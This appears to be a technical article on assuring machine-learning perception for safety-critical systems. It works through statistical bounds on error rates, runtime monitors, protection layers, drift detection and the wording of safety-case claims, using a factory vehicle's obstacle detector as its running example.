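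Wrong labels in the test data can hide failures. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, the cautious assumption is that each one hides a failure, so the failure rate counted in the test must be 0.1 percentage points below the permitted rate.

| Case | Allowed failure rate in the test | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All use in scope, no monitor | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.05% of use out of scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
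| The same, with a monitor that catches 30% of failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| The same, with a location check as well | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

In the first row, the wrong labels lower the limit on misses from below 149 to below 64. In this example, correcting the labels would help more than adding the monitor.

### Checking the arithmetic

The equation with the monitor is an approximation. The monitor's detection rate applies only to failures within the operating domain, so the exact expression is p(1 − o)(1 − d) + o. The exact value is larger by p × o × d, which is negligible here at about 3 in 10 million. The paper also contains two misprints. Its equation without a monitor should end in 1 − (1 − p)(1 − o), and the inequality sign in its bound on the detection rate is reversed.

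The bounds on p and d each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so the analyst can claim only 99.98% confidence that both hold. To claim 99.99% for the pair, each bound needs 99.995% confidence. The out-of-scope share rests partly on expert judgement, so no sampling calculation can give a confidence level for it.

The 200 failures in the monitor example would also be too many. Among 100,000 test images, they would put the upper bound on p at about 0.0026, above every limit in the table. With p at that bound and d = 0.30, the violation probability is 0.0023.

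An analyst can get a tighter result from the same data by counting only the failures that the monitor did not catch. There are 115 of these, which gives an upper bound of 0.0016 and a violation probability of 0.0021. This still misses the target, but it comes closer and needs only one statistical bound. In the factory, the stopping rule acts as the monitor, so the analyst would count the blocked encounters that the model reported as clear with a score of at least 0.95. The form's second requirement already limits this number.

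The equation also implies that even a perfect model cannot bring the total below the share of all use that is both out of scope and undetected. If the factory adopted the target of 0.002 and encounters were spread evenly over an eight-hour shift, 58 seconds of undetected use outside the operating domain would be enough to reach that target.

### A shift that weakens the monitor

Dataset shift can push the total above the target without changing the model's failure rate. A monitor based on the confidence score catches failures with low scores. If new lamps raise the scores of wrong outputs, more failures get past it. Suppose the model still fails on 0.21% of images, but the monitor now catches 10% of the failures instead of 30%:

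0.0021 × (1 − 0.0005 − 0.10) + 0.0005 ≈ 0.0024

The total was just under 0.0020 before the shift. A team that tracked only the model's accuracy would have seen no change. In practice, a shift that makes the model overconfident will often make it less accurate too. If the failure rate also doubled, the total would be 0.0043.

The analyst therefore has to decide whether the new lamps belong to the operating domain. If they do, staff need to measure p and d under those lamps rather than keep the old values. If they don't, the analyst treats any driving under them as out of scope and assumes a failure rate of 100%.

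### From decisions to hours

The stop-sign target applies to each image, but safety standards usually set hourly rates for functions that run continuously. At ten frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames. If the model wrongly clears a blocked path in one frame out of 10,000, it will make 3.6 such errors an hour on average, whether or not the errors are independent.

The number of separate hazards depends on whether the errors are independent. If they were, almost every wrong frame would be a separate event, and 97% of hours would contain at least one. But errors tend to persist across the frames of one encounter. If each error lasts for the three seconds that a pallet is in view, 30 wrong frames make up one event. An event then occurs about every eight hours, and only 11% of hours contain one. The 36,000 frames are therefore not 36,000 independent opportunities for a hazard, nor would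 they be 36,000 independent tests.

Assuming independence can also make a system look much safer than it is. Pai's example is a model that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The system is allowed to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six, so the system fails if the model misses it in seven or more.

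If the images are independent, as Pai assumes, the model could miss the sign in 12.4% of images and the system would still just meet the target. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10%, which would make the system fail in about 5 of 100,000 operations. But if the model always missed a sign in either all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate would make the system fail in 10% of operations, 500 times the target. Even a little dependence can make the failure rate exceed the target. If fog makes the model miss the sign in all 12 images in 1% of operations, the system fails in at least 1% of operations, even if the model's average miss rate is below 10%.

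Salay and colleagues handle this with a "linking expression", which bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors using the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. In one of their examples, repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle lead to a wrong estimate of its speed and then a dangerous left turn. The expression can differ between conditions because rain, for example, may change how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

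### Hourly rates for a robot arm and the factory vehicle

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, calculate an hourly rate for a robot arm that works near people. Their system predicts a person's movements from camera images and stops the arm if the person could reach its path. It checks the arm's planned motion every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. The calculation is:

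dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × P(prediction fails) × P(dangerous contact | prediction fails)

The test recordings overlap, so neighbouring samples show almost the same movement. The researchers therefore used a smaller effective sample size to bound the probability of a failed prediction. For the last factor, they replayed failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm, and four of these led to a dangerous failure. The resulting bound is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with 99.999% confidence.

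This is just below one in a million, the upper limit of the safety level that such robots commonly have to meet. But predictions fail in about 1.3% of checks, or almost 12,000 times an hour. The low final rate depends mostly on where people are when a prediction fails. In the simulation, the person could be anywhere within 10 metres of the arm and was in its path for 2.3 minutes an hour. In a more crowded workshop, the same software would have a higher rate. Thumm and colleagues call their result necessary but not sufficient for that safety level, which also requires measures against common-cause and software faults.

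For the factory vehicle, it is simplest to use encounters as the unit for both the test and the rate. Suppose there are six encounters an hour, and 0.5% of them are out of scope. Suppose also that staff have shown that the vehicle drives on in at most 1% of encounters within the operating domain. The vehicle then drives on in at most 0.01 × 0.995 + 0.005, or about 1.5%, of all encounters, which is at most 0.09 times an hour, or once every 11 hours. For the hazard rate to stay within one per million hours, the other safeguards may fail in only one of 90,000 such events.

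Analysts often use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a hazard, to divide a system's target among its parts. Dong and colleagues build theirs from a HAZOP by linking the causes and consequences in its worksheet into chains of events. They try different failure rates for the components until they find a practical combination that meets the system's target.

Driving the vehicle and waiting for failures is rarely practical at such low rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example with 2,000 failure-free hours and assumes that failures occur independently at a constant rate. By the rule of three, those hours support an upper limit of about 0.0015 failures per hour with 95% confidence. An upper limit of one failure per million hours would take three million failure-free hours, or about 340 years of continuous driving by one vehicle.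 Failures with a common cause need separate estimates, and the framework notes that rare failures provide little data for estimating how strongly they depend on one another.

### Why learned bounds fail at very low rates

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, use predictions of how other drivers will move to explain why demanding a much higher confidence score does not work. A prediction method draws a region that should contain another car's path with probability 1 − δ, and the self-driving car plans around that region.

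In the published methods the researchers reviewed, δ was never lower than 0.001. If the chance of a safety violation in each ten-second period were 0.001, one would occur about every three hours. The researchers put the equivalent figure for human drivers below 1 in 10 million, and argue that self-driving cars need 1 in 100 million or less.

One study tested several methods on drone recordings of German motorways. It deliberately made the task easy by using only test situations with close matches in the training data and by giving each method the driver's target lane. Regions based on a Gaussian distribution (bell curve) seemed usable down to a δ of about 0.01. For rarer events, the predicted probabilities were often wrong by several orders of magnitude, and combining up to four bell curves did not help.

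A method can avoid assuming a distribution by estimating the region directly from the data, but for rare events this takes an impractical amount of data. Seeing a one-in-a-million event takes about a million recorded trajectories, and estimating its frequency reliably takes many more. Cheng and colleagues found that the smallest δ they could estimate accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. By extrapolation, a δ of 1 in 100 million would require trillions of kilometres of driving. All cars and trucks in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018. A theoretical lower bound on the data required also grows at least in proportion to 1/δ, so a better algorithm is unlikely to solve the problem.

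Confidence scores have the same limitation. With two classes, the softmax function gives a score of 0.99999999 when the logits differ by 18.4, and nothing prevents a network from producing such a gap. But it would take about 300 million independent outputs with this score, and no errors, to show that such outputs are wrong at most once in 100 million.

Cheng and colleagues note that engineers seldom require such a low failure rate from a single module and instead combine several independent ones. They consider independence a reasonable assumption for sensor errors but not for predictions of human behaviour. One unexpected swerve can cause every predictor to fail at once.

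### Confidence predictions with proven bounds

At less extreme rates, an analyst can replace the score with an interval with a proven guarantee. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) sorts held-out outputs into K bins by score and calculates a binomial confidence interval for the share of correct outputs in each bin. Each interval has at most a δ/K chance of missing its bin's true accuracy, so all the intervals contain the true accuracies of their bins with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The planner can then compare the lower end of the interval with its threshold.

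With 20 bins and δ = 1%, a bin of 1,000 outputs, all correct, has a lower limit of 99.2%. The original scores in that bin may have been 0.9999, but the test does not support a figure that high.

Using the proven bounds on each bin's accuracy instead of its average accuracy can determine whether a system meets its target. In one experiment, Park and colleagues let a fast classifier answer when it was confident enough and passed the other images to a slower, more accurate one. They allowed the combination an error rate of up to 24.3%, two percentage points above the slow classifier's 22.3%. Thresholds based on bin averages gave an error rate of 24.5%, while thresholds based on the proven bounds gave 23.3%.

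In another experiment, a simulated robot moved around indoors and stopped when a network's estimate of the danger reached a threshold. Without this rule, only about 30% of its runs were safe. The researchers bounded the risk with the rule as follows:

P(unsafe run) ≤ P(run is unsafe without the rule) × P(network misses the danger when the run first becomes unsafe)

Each factor gets half of the permitted chance of error, so the joint confidence is correct. The second factor uses only one image from each unsafe run, so runs with many similar frames do not inflate the sample size.

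Their threshold kept the share of unsafe runs within the 10% limit, although the robot reached its goal less often. A simpler rule stopped the robot whenever the estimated danger equalled or exceeded the limit. This rule treats the score as a true probability, as the short argument about the factory vehicle does, and it failed when the limit was 3%.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration data and later inputs come from the same distribution. Park and colleagues exclude changed inputs and deliberate attacks, and they tested the robot only in simulation. For the factory vehicle, their method could provide a proven statement about the test conditions in place of the claim that scores are calibrated, but new lamps would invalidate both.

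### For and against using a number

Safety engineers disagree about whether to put numbers on such arguments. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a historical example for each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. A number would have exposed the disagreement. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, engineers worried about how the space shuttle's rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

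The main objection is that the numbers look more precise than the evidence justifies. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found that all could produce implausible results. In one example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

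Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should first check whether the argument is logically sound. They would reject an argument that relied on a claim with 0.01% confidence and never calculate a number for it. This rules out the absurd cases, but the numbers for plausible claims still come partly from judgement, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. They also report that few practitioners in the surveys they cite are enthusiastic about numerical methods.

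Numbers are most useful for showing which assumption matters. Without the stop-sign equation, few people would guess that a drop in the monitor's detection rate from 30% to 10% is enough to miss the target. But a team with a numerical target may stop making improvements once it meets the target. Kläs and colleagues therefore add a separate argument that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, so the team still has to make any practicable improvements.

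A reported confidence level should cover every claim the hazard rate depends on, not only the sampling error. Suppose the factory's hazard rate depends on four claims, and the analyst's doubt is 5% about the operating conditions, 2% about the labels, 1% about the software and 0.01% about the sampling. Whether or not these doubts are related, the probability that at least one claim is false is at most their sum, 8.01%. A report that mentioned only "99.99% confidence" would leave out 8 percentage points of that total. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend summing doubts for general use, because it gives very low confidence in large arguments, but the sum can show where to investigate further.

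They also give a formula for the effect of such doubt on the risk:

overall risk = P(argument is right) × risk if right + P(argument is wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the calculated rate is one hazard per million hours, the analyst is 92% confident in the argument, and the rate would be 100 per million hours if the argument were wrong. The overall rate is then 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 100, or about nine hazards per million hours. Almost all of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, and collecting more test frames from the same conditions would barely reduce it.

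## Relying on the score as a safeguard in operation

The argument behind a hazard rate may be wrong, so the site also relies on its other safeguards, and someone will want to count the stopping rule among them. Engineers often account for safeguards with layer of protection analysis. They multiply how often something goes wrong by each layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer fails when needed.

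In Chambers's illustrative example for the factory vehicle, concept drift causes a navigation error that would end in a collision with an object. The error happens 0.1 times a year, and the target for collisions is 1 in 100,000 a year.

| Protection layer | Probability of failure | Chambers's note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal anomaly detector that puts the vehicle in a safe state | 0.1 | May fail with the main AI if both trained on similar data |
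| Operator who can take over remotely | 0.1 | Fatigue, slow response |
| Second, AI-based LiDAR system for avoiding collisions | 0.01 | Different sensor and algorithm make shared failures less likely |
| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software |

The result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one collision in a million years, a tenth of the rate the target allows.

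### When one cause disables several layers

This multiplication is valid only if each figure is the layer's chance of failing when drift has caused an error and the other layers have failed. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several layers at once. Drift could be such a cause here, because it has already caused an error in the main AI and may also make the anomaly detector fail.

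| Layers that the drift disables | Collisions per year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 times lower |
| Anomaly detector | 1 in 100,000 | Equal |
| Anomaly detector and LiDAR system | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times higher |

The case in the last row is less likely because the LiDAR system uses a different sensor. But black film, for example, might reflect too little light for both the camera and the laser.

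Even occasional shared failures can push the collision rate above its target. If 5% of drift events disable both AI-based layers, and the layers otherwise fail independently, they fail together in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 5.1%, of drift events instead of 0.1%. The collision rate is then five times the target. To meet the target, drift may disable both layers in at most 0.9% of events. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 330 drift events without a shared failure, and this vehicle has one drift event every ten years.

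The two human layers can also fail together. The emergency stop button is independent of the AI software, but someone still has to notice the danger and press it. If the same inattentive operator is responsible for the button and the remote override, both layers fail in 10% of cases rather than 1%, and the result is again exactly at the target.

A failure probability of 0.1 for the stopping rule means that it stops the vehicle in nine out of ten cases where "path clear" is wrong. To support this figure with 95% confidence, staff would need at least 29 independent wrong outputs, all scoring below 0.95. A figure of 0.01 would require at least 299. The wrong outputs must also come from the shifted conditions, because those are the conditions the rule has to protect against. Without such evidence, the analyst should set the rule's failure probability to 1, which gives it no credit.

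The analyst must also avoid counting the stopping rule twice. The limit in the form's second requirement already includes the rule's effect, so if the analyst takes the frequency of the initiating event from that limit, the rule can't also count as a protection layer.

### Uncertainty wrappers

A safeguard can depend less on the model's logits if a separate component estimates the error rate. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe such a component, called an uncertainty wrapper. It treats the model as a black box and works as follows:

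1. Engineers list factors that affect the quality of the input, such as rain, distance or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each one in operation.
2. They run the model on labelled data and record these factors and whether each output was right.
3. A decision tree uses the factors to divide the data into groups with similar error rates.
4. On new, representative data, the engineers count the errors in each group and calculate an upper bound, u, at a chosen level of confidence.
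5. In operation, the wrapper finds the group to which the current input belongs and looks up its bound.
6. A scope model estimates the chance, o, that the system is outside its operating domain, for example from its position.

As in the stop-sign equation, every out-of-scope output counts as wrong, so the combined estimate is u(1 − o) + o.

In the earlier test, the upper bounds for outputs above the threshold were 4.5% on dry floors and 11.2% on wet ones. With o = 0.2%, the wrapper would return 4.7% and 11.4%. Under a limit of 5%, the vehicle would keep going on dry floors and stop on wet ones. But the vehicle needs a reliable way to detect a wet floor, or the wrapper will look up the wrong bound.

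A decision tree can also make the estimate jump, for instance when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives on simulated images of pedestrians, with a confidence level of 99.99%. One of these, a random forest, averages many trees and had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 against 0.122). But its reliability term was much worse (0.113 against 0.0007), and about half of that came from overconfidence. All five alternatives were more overconfident than the tree, so the tree seems the better choice for a safety application despite its jumps.

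*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) extends the method to medical data. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends it to sequences of outputs and reports less overconfidence than with three simpler ways of combining the uncertainties of successive outputs.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) turn a fault tree for a self-parking car into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, and update it with live readings of weather and lighting. Experts supply many of the initial probabilities, so the result is weaker evidence than a bound calculated from counted errors.

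Shift can also degrade a separate component. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, note that a network trained in advance to judge whether a robot is safe often loses its calibration when the images change. The same could happen to a network that detects wet floors for the wrapper.

### Four ways to act on an estimate

Groß and colleagues compare four ways to use an uncertainty estimate in their simulated convoy. The following vehicle needs to know how well the leading vehicle's tyres grip the road. Better grip lets the leader stop sooner, so underestimating it is dangerous. Without a model, the follower has to assume the best possible grip and keep a long distance. The table gives the average safe distance for a reaction time of 0.1 seconds.

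| Design | What the software does | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Always assumes the best possible grip | 14.7 m |
| Fixed estimate | Uses one uncertainty figure from development | 13.7 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | Uses the model's value if its uncertainty is acceptable, otherwise the worst case | 12.6 m |
| Adaptive supervisor | The same, but accepts more uncertainty when a driver is supervising | 12.3 m |
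| Safety margin selector | Picks a value cautious enough to keep the uncertainty acceptable | 10.6 m |
| Adaptive margin selector | The same, with a limit that depends on supervision | 10.4 m |

The factory's stopping rule is an uncertainty supervisor whose worst case is "path blocked". A margin selector needs a quantity that can vary, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. With one, the vehicle could slow down as that distance became less certain, and would make fewer needless stops.

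The best design shortened the distance by 29%, but only by 13% with a reaction time of 0.8 seconds. For an inaccurate model on a road with good grip, the supervisor and the margin selector did not improve on the worst case. The simulation calculated the uncertainty from the same distribution it used for the grip, so the estimates were always right. It therefore measured the benefit of good estimates but did not test the danger when a shift makes them too low.

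### Why an out-of-scope detector earns no credit

The wrapper's scope model can check a position against a map, but it can't use a map to tell whether a pallet is of an unfamiliar kind. General detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to cover such cases. As Kläs and colleagues objected, nobody has the representative sample of unfamiliar inputs needed to measure how often these detectors catch them. Engineers can, however, measure how often the detectors raise false alarms inside the operating domain.

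Suppose a detector catches 99% of gloves over the lens and 20% of pallets in black film. It catches 91% of unfamiliar inputs overall if nine out of ten are gloves and the rest are pallets, but 28% if the proportions are reversed. Nobody knows the real mix, which will also include things nobody has thought of.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible under some conditions, although these may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds another negative result but notes that detectors perform reasonably well on benchmarks. The negative results are compatible with this performance because a benchmark fixes the unfamiliar inputs in advance.

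Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the two most common detector designs, which treat either high uncertainty or a large distance from the training data as a sign of an unfamiliar input. A half-hidden ordinary pallet may get a low score although it is in scope, and a pallet in black film may get a high one because it looks like a dark floor. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not fix this mismatch. The factory can still use such a detector as an extra precaution if the calculation sets the detector's failure probability to 1.

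### Drift tests and late labels

Once the vehicle is in use, the easiest monitors to run need no labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes one that uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare recent scores with a stored sample from known conditions. The stored sample stays fixed, because updating it would let slow drift become part of the reference. In the main experiments, the sample was the first 100 or 200 scores. A factory that did the same would have to clean the lens before collecting the sample, or the monitor would treat the effects of dust as normal.

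Such tests can raise an alarm for harmless changes and miss dangerous ones, such as the new rule about the pedestrian lane. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) monitored 22 inputs to a mental-health classifier. Some alerts appeared before the drift began, and the alerts did not track its size. Tests on the three most important inputs found no shift. An alarm based on labelled outcomes went off soon after performance began to fall if the labels arrived immediately. If they arrived months to years late, as is realistic in mental health, the alarm never went off during the simulation.

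The factory can get some labels much faster. If the safety laser scanners force a stop just after the model outputs "path clear" with a high score, the model was probably wrong. The absence of a stop is only weak evidence that the model was right, because the scanners may not detect an overhanging load. Staff therefore still need to label a random sample.

### Tests that can run indefinitely

Even when labels are available, repeatedly testing calibration against them raises the chance of a false alarm. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that someone who checks calibration every day at the usual 5% level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year. If the checks are independent, the chance is already 51% after two weeks. The monthly check from the HAZOP worksheet, which gives a false alarm in about 2% of months, has a one-in-five chance of giving at least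 one in a year.

A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose staff accept a 1% error rate among outputs scoring above the threshold and want to detect a rise to 5%. They start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 5 for every wrong output and by 0.959 for every right one. As long as the error rate is at most 1% and the outputs are independent, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs.

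If the error rate is 5% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 90 labelled outputs on average. But after 500 outputs with five errors, the stake has shrunk to about three millionths, so a later rise in the error rate would take much longer to detect. Farran's monitor addresses this by combining bets that start at every possible time. It tests for any lasting change in how outcomes relate to predictions, rather than for a particular error rate.

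Farran tested the monitor on simulated data, using a model that predicts a number. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of runs and detected the change in essentially all the others. The average delay was 77 labelled outcomes for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for a change that began in a small part of the input range. At 100 labels a month, the last delay would be about 19 months. An established method, ADWIN, was faster in all three cases and had fewer false alarms, but it cannot guarantee a low false-alarm rate over an unlimited period. Farran's monitor can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, and it does not detect miscalibration present from the start, so it cannot replace the error count.

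In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the need for true labels by using a second model to label most of the data and a few true labels to correct for its mistakes. In one test, they gradually added noise to images and supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate, averaged since the start, passed its limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760. A test that used only the true labels raised it at about step 800, and a method without true labels never did. They allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would delay the alarm.

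The monitor can track the Brier score instead of the error rate, as *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does, so that it also reacts to a loss of calibration. With either measure, an average over all outputs since the start responds slowly after a long good period. If 1% of the first 1,000 outputs are wrong and the error rate then jumps to 10%, the average passes 5% only after another 800 outputs.

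### CUBICS: a failure estimate for each situation

A monitor that pools all conditions can miss a problem in a rare one. CUBICS, a method from Herd and colleagues, divides the operating domain into situations and updates a separate failure estimate for each as evidence arrives. When the current situation is uncertain, CUBICS splits the evidence among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% chance that the floor is wet, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for wet floors and 0.2 to the count for dry ones.

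In a simulation with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, the estimates moved towards the true failure rates over 5,000 operations, with more uncertainty remaining in the estimates for rare situations. Each simulated situation had a constant failure rate, as the method assumes, so the result confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold.

Herd and colleagues also applied CUBICS to an object detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a collection of American road scenes. The table gives the results for detecting people. The last column is the one-sided binomial bound used earlier, computed by treating each person as an independent trial.

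| Situation | Found | Missed | CUBICS estimate of share found | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 64% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 54% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 9% |

The pooled figure does not show the collapse in fog. CUBICS also gives an overall estimate that accounts for how little is known about rare situations. This estimate has the same average as the pooled figure but about 21 times the uncertainty.

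The estimates for rare situations should not go directly into a safety argument. CUBICS starts from an assumed 50% and adjusts it as data arrive. The detector missed the only truck in the images of foggy nights, yet the estimated share of trucks it would find in those conditions was 33%. Herd and colleagues report a high uncertainty alongside this figure, but an engineer who copied only the estimate would be too optimistic, a problem that using the lower bound avoids.

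Misclassified conditions also make the estimates too high. When the researchers assigned even a small portion of the clear-day results to foggy dawns, the estimate for fog rose visibly. CUBICS also gives old and new evidence equal weight, so a worn lens would change its estimates as slowly as it would change an average taken since the start. The method cannot warn about a situation that nobody put on the list.

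### What should trigger a new analysis

Chambers recommends replacing one-off assessments with reassessment whenever certain triggers occur. For the factory vehicle, these could be:

| Trigger | Immediate response | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change to the model, camera, lamps, floor, traffic or site rules | Delay the change | List of foreseeable shifts; error counts for the affected conditions |
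| Sequential test on labelled outputs raises an alarm | Drive at a speed that is safe without the camera model | Error counts in every situation, once staff know the cause |
| Laser scanners force a stop after a high "path clear" score | Save and label the frames | HAZOP worksheet, if the cause is new |
| Drift test on images or scores raises an alarm | Label a sample of recent outputs | Error counts, if the sample contains too many errors |
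| New type of load or vehicle arrives | Keep it off the route | Operating domain and test set |
| Another protection layer changes, such as an anomaly detector retrained on the camera model's data | Give the changed layer no credit | Protection-layer calculation |

The team should agree in advance on how to respond to an alarm, including who may restart normal operation. Otherwise, after a false alarm on a busy day, everyone could ignore the next one.

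Chambers also warns that periodic or trigger-based reassessment can miss risks that change over time. Staff therefore have to keep labelling random samples even when no alarm has gone off, and a month without new labels should count as a trigger.

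## Writing the assumption into a safety case and reviewing it

The error counts, monitors and triggers all support one claim in the vehicle's safety case. A supplier might word it as "the model is well calibrated (ECE 1%)". Hardly anything that happens in the factory could refute that claim, because no model version, score range or conditions are specified. Even after a collision, the supplier could reply that the ECE was 1% on the test data.

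A claim that the analyst can defend is longer:

> In this building, on dry floors, with the main lamps on and a lens cleaned within the past week, version 2.3 of the camera model outputs "path clear" with a score of 0.95 or above in at most 1% of encounters with obstacles. At most 1% of its "path clear" outputs with such scores are wrong. Both limits hold with 95% confidence. The claim expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if the model, camera, lamps, floor, traffic, loads or site rules change.

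This wording leaves out wet floors and emergency lighting, where the model did badly, so the site has to keep the vehicle out of those conditions. It also tightens the form's limit from 5% to 1%. For both limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 97.5% confidence. That takes 368 independent outputs and 368 independent encounters, all without an error, instead of 299 of each.

Events in the factory can refute this claim. Four or more misses in 100 independent encounters, for example, would be strong evidence against it.

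### From the claim to an argument

The best-known method for building such an argument is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a diagram template for its part of the safety argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) also provides templates. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins et al., 2025) objects that these templates lack guidance on linking the argument to the development work.

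For the factory vehicle, the claim could rest on six smaller claims. The last column lists defeaters, which are findings that would invalidate a claim or the evidence for it.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| The planner uses the score that staff tested | Software trace; test with a blocked path on the installed system | The vehicle runs a compressed copy of the model; the planner reads the wrong class |
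| The test frames represent the stated conditions | Record of date, lighting, floor and load for each frame | All frames come from two weeks in May; a common load is missing |
| The labels are right | A second person relabels a random sample | The second person finds obstacles in frames labelled "clear" |
| Both error limits hold | 368 outputs and 368 encounters without an error | Many encounters show the same pallet in the same place; someone used the frames to choose the threshold |
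| The vehicle stays within the stated conditions | Light sensor, cleaning log, delivery rules | Staff send the vehicle across a wet floor; the log has gaps |
| Staff will notice a change | Monthly labelled sample; list of triggers | A month passes without labels; nobody responds to an alarm |

Compression is easy to overlook. The stop-sign detector in Paterson and colleagues' main example runs on a small computer in the vehicle, which needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely. They recommend repeating the verification on that computer. In the factory, if a rounding change widened the gap between the logits by 0.1, a "path clear" score would rise from 0.946 to 0.951, and the vehicle would drive on instead of stopping.

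AMLAS gives little guidance on confidence scores. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using a model's confidence in an output, when the model reports it, to help with monitoring, but neither they nor Paterson and colleagues discuss calibration. The stop-sign detector has to reach a mean average precision of 0.90 in specified ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions. Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector could meet this requirement even if a threshold of 0.95 on its scores were useless. The analyst should add the two error limits as safety requirements in the second stage of AMLAS.

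Two of its recommendations on data also affect the scores. Paterson and colleagues require equal numbers of each road sign in the stop-sign data, which helps the model learn rare signs but creates a label shift. Suppose the factory trained and calibrated its model on equal numbers of clear and blocked frames. In an aisle that is clear in 95% of frames, "path clear" outputs scored 0.97 would then be right 99.8% of the time, so the vehicle would stop too often. Verification data should over-represent difficult cases, which helps to find faults, but the overall error rate on such data is not the rate to expect in use. The analyst needs to count errors separately for each condition or use a second, representative sample.

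AMLAS is more helpful on changed conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that developers tested only in daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver if it falls too low. In the factory, the condition "with the main lamps on" likewise needs a sensor, a limit in lux and a planned response.

### Doubts that more test frames cannot remove

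Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, also warn against treating softmax outputs as probabilities, but most of their article is about doubts in the safety argument itself. These doubts can concern the argument's context, evidence or inferences. For the factory vehicle, a reviewer might ask whether "dry floor" includes a damp patch (context), whether the labels are right (evidence), and whether a limit on missed obstacles protects a person who steps in front of the vehicle (inference). For each point, the safety case should justify the assertion, state the remaining doubts and explain why they are acceptable.

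Burton and Herd also use a hierarchy of uncertainty from the work of Sheila Dow:

| Level | Source of uncertainty | Example in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance | Whether the model will miss the next pallet |
| 2 | Limited statistical evidence | The true miss rate could be above 1% despite 368 encounters without a miss |
| 3 | Incomplete or unsuitable evidence | The frames from May may not represent November |
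| 4 | Poor understanding of how the situation works | Something that nobody listed, such as a new floor polish, may affect the scores |

The claim's "95% confidence" covers only the first two levels, so more frames from the same two weeks would not settle the doubts about November or the floor polish. Burton and Herd consider reliable numbers impossible at the fourth level, so the argument there depends on judgement.

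Developers sometimes discover such a gap only once the system is in use. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had applied AMLAS. During deployment, it emerged that the system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the design work had missed. The developers had to re-evaluate their original hazard analysis.

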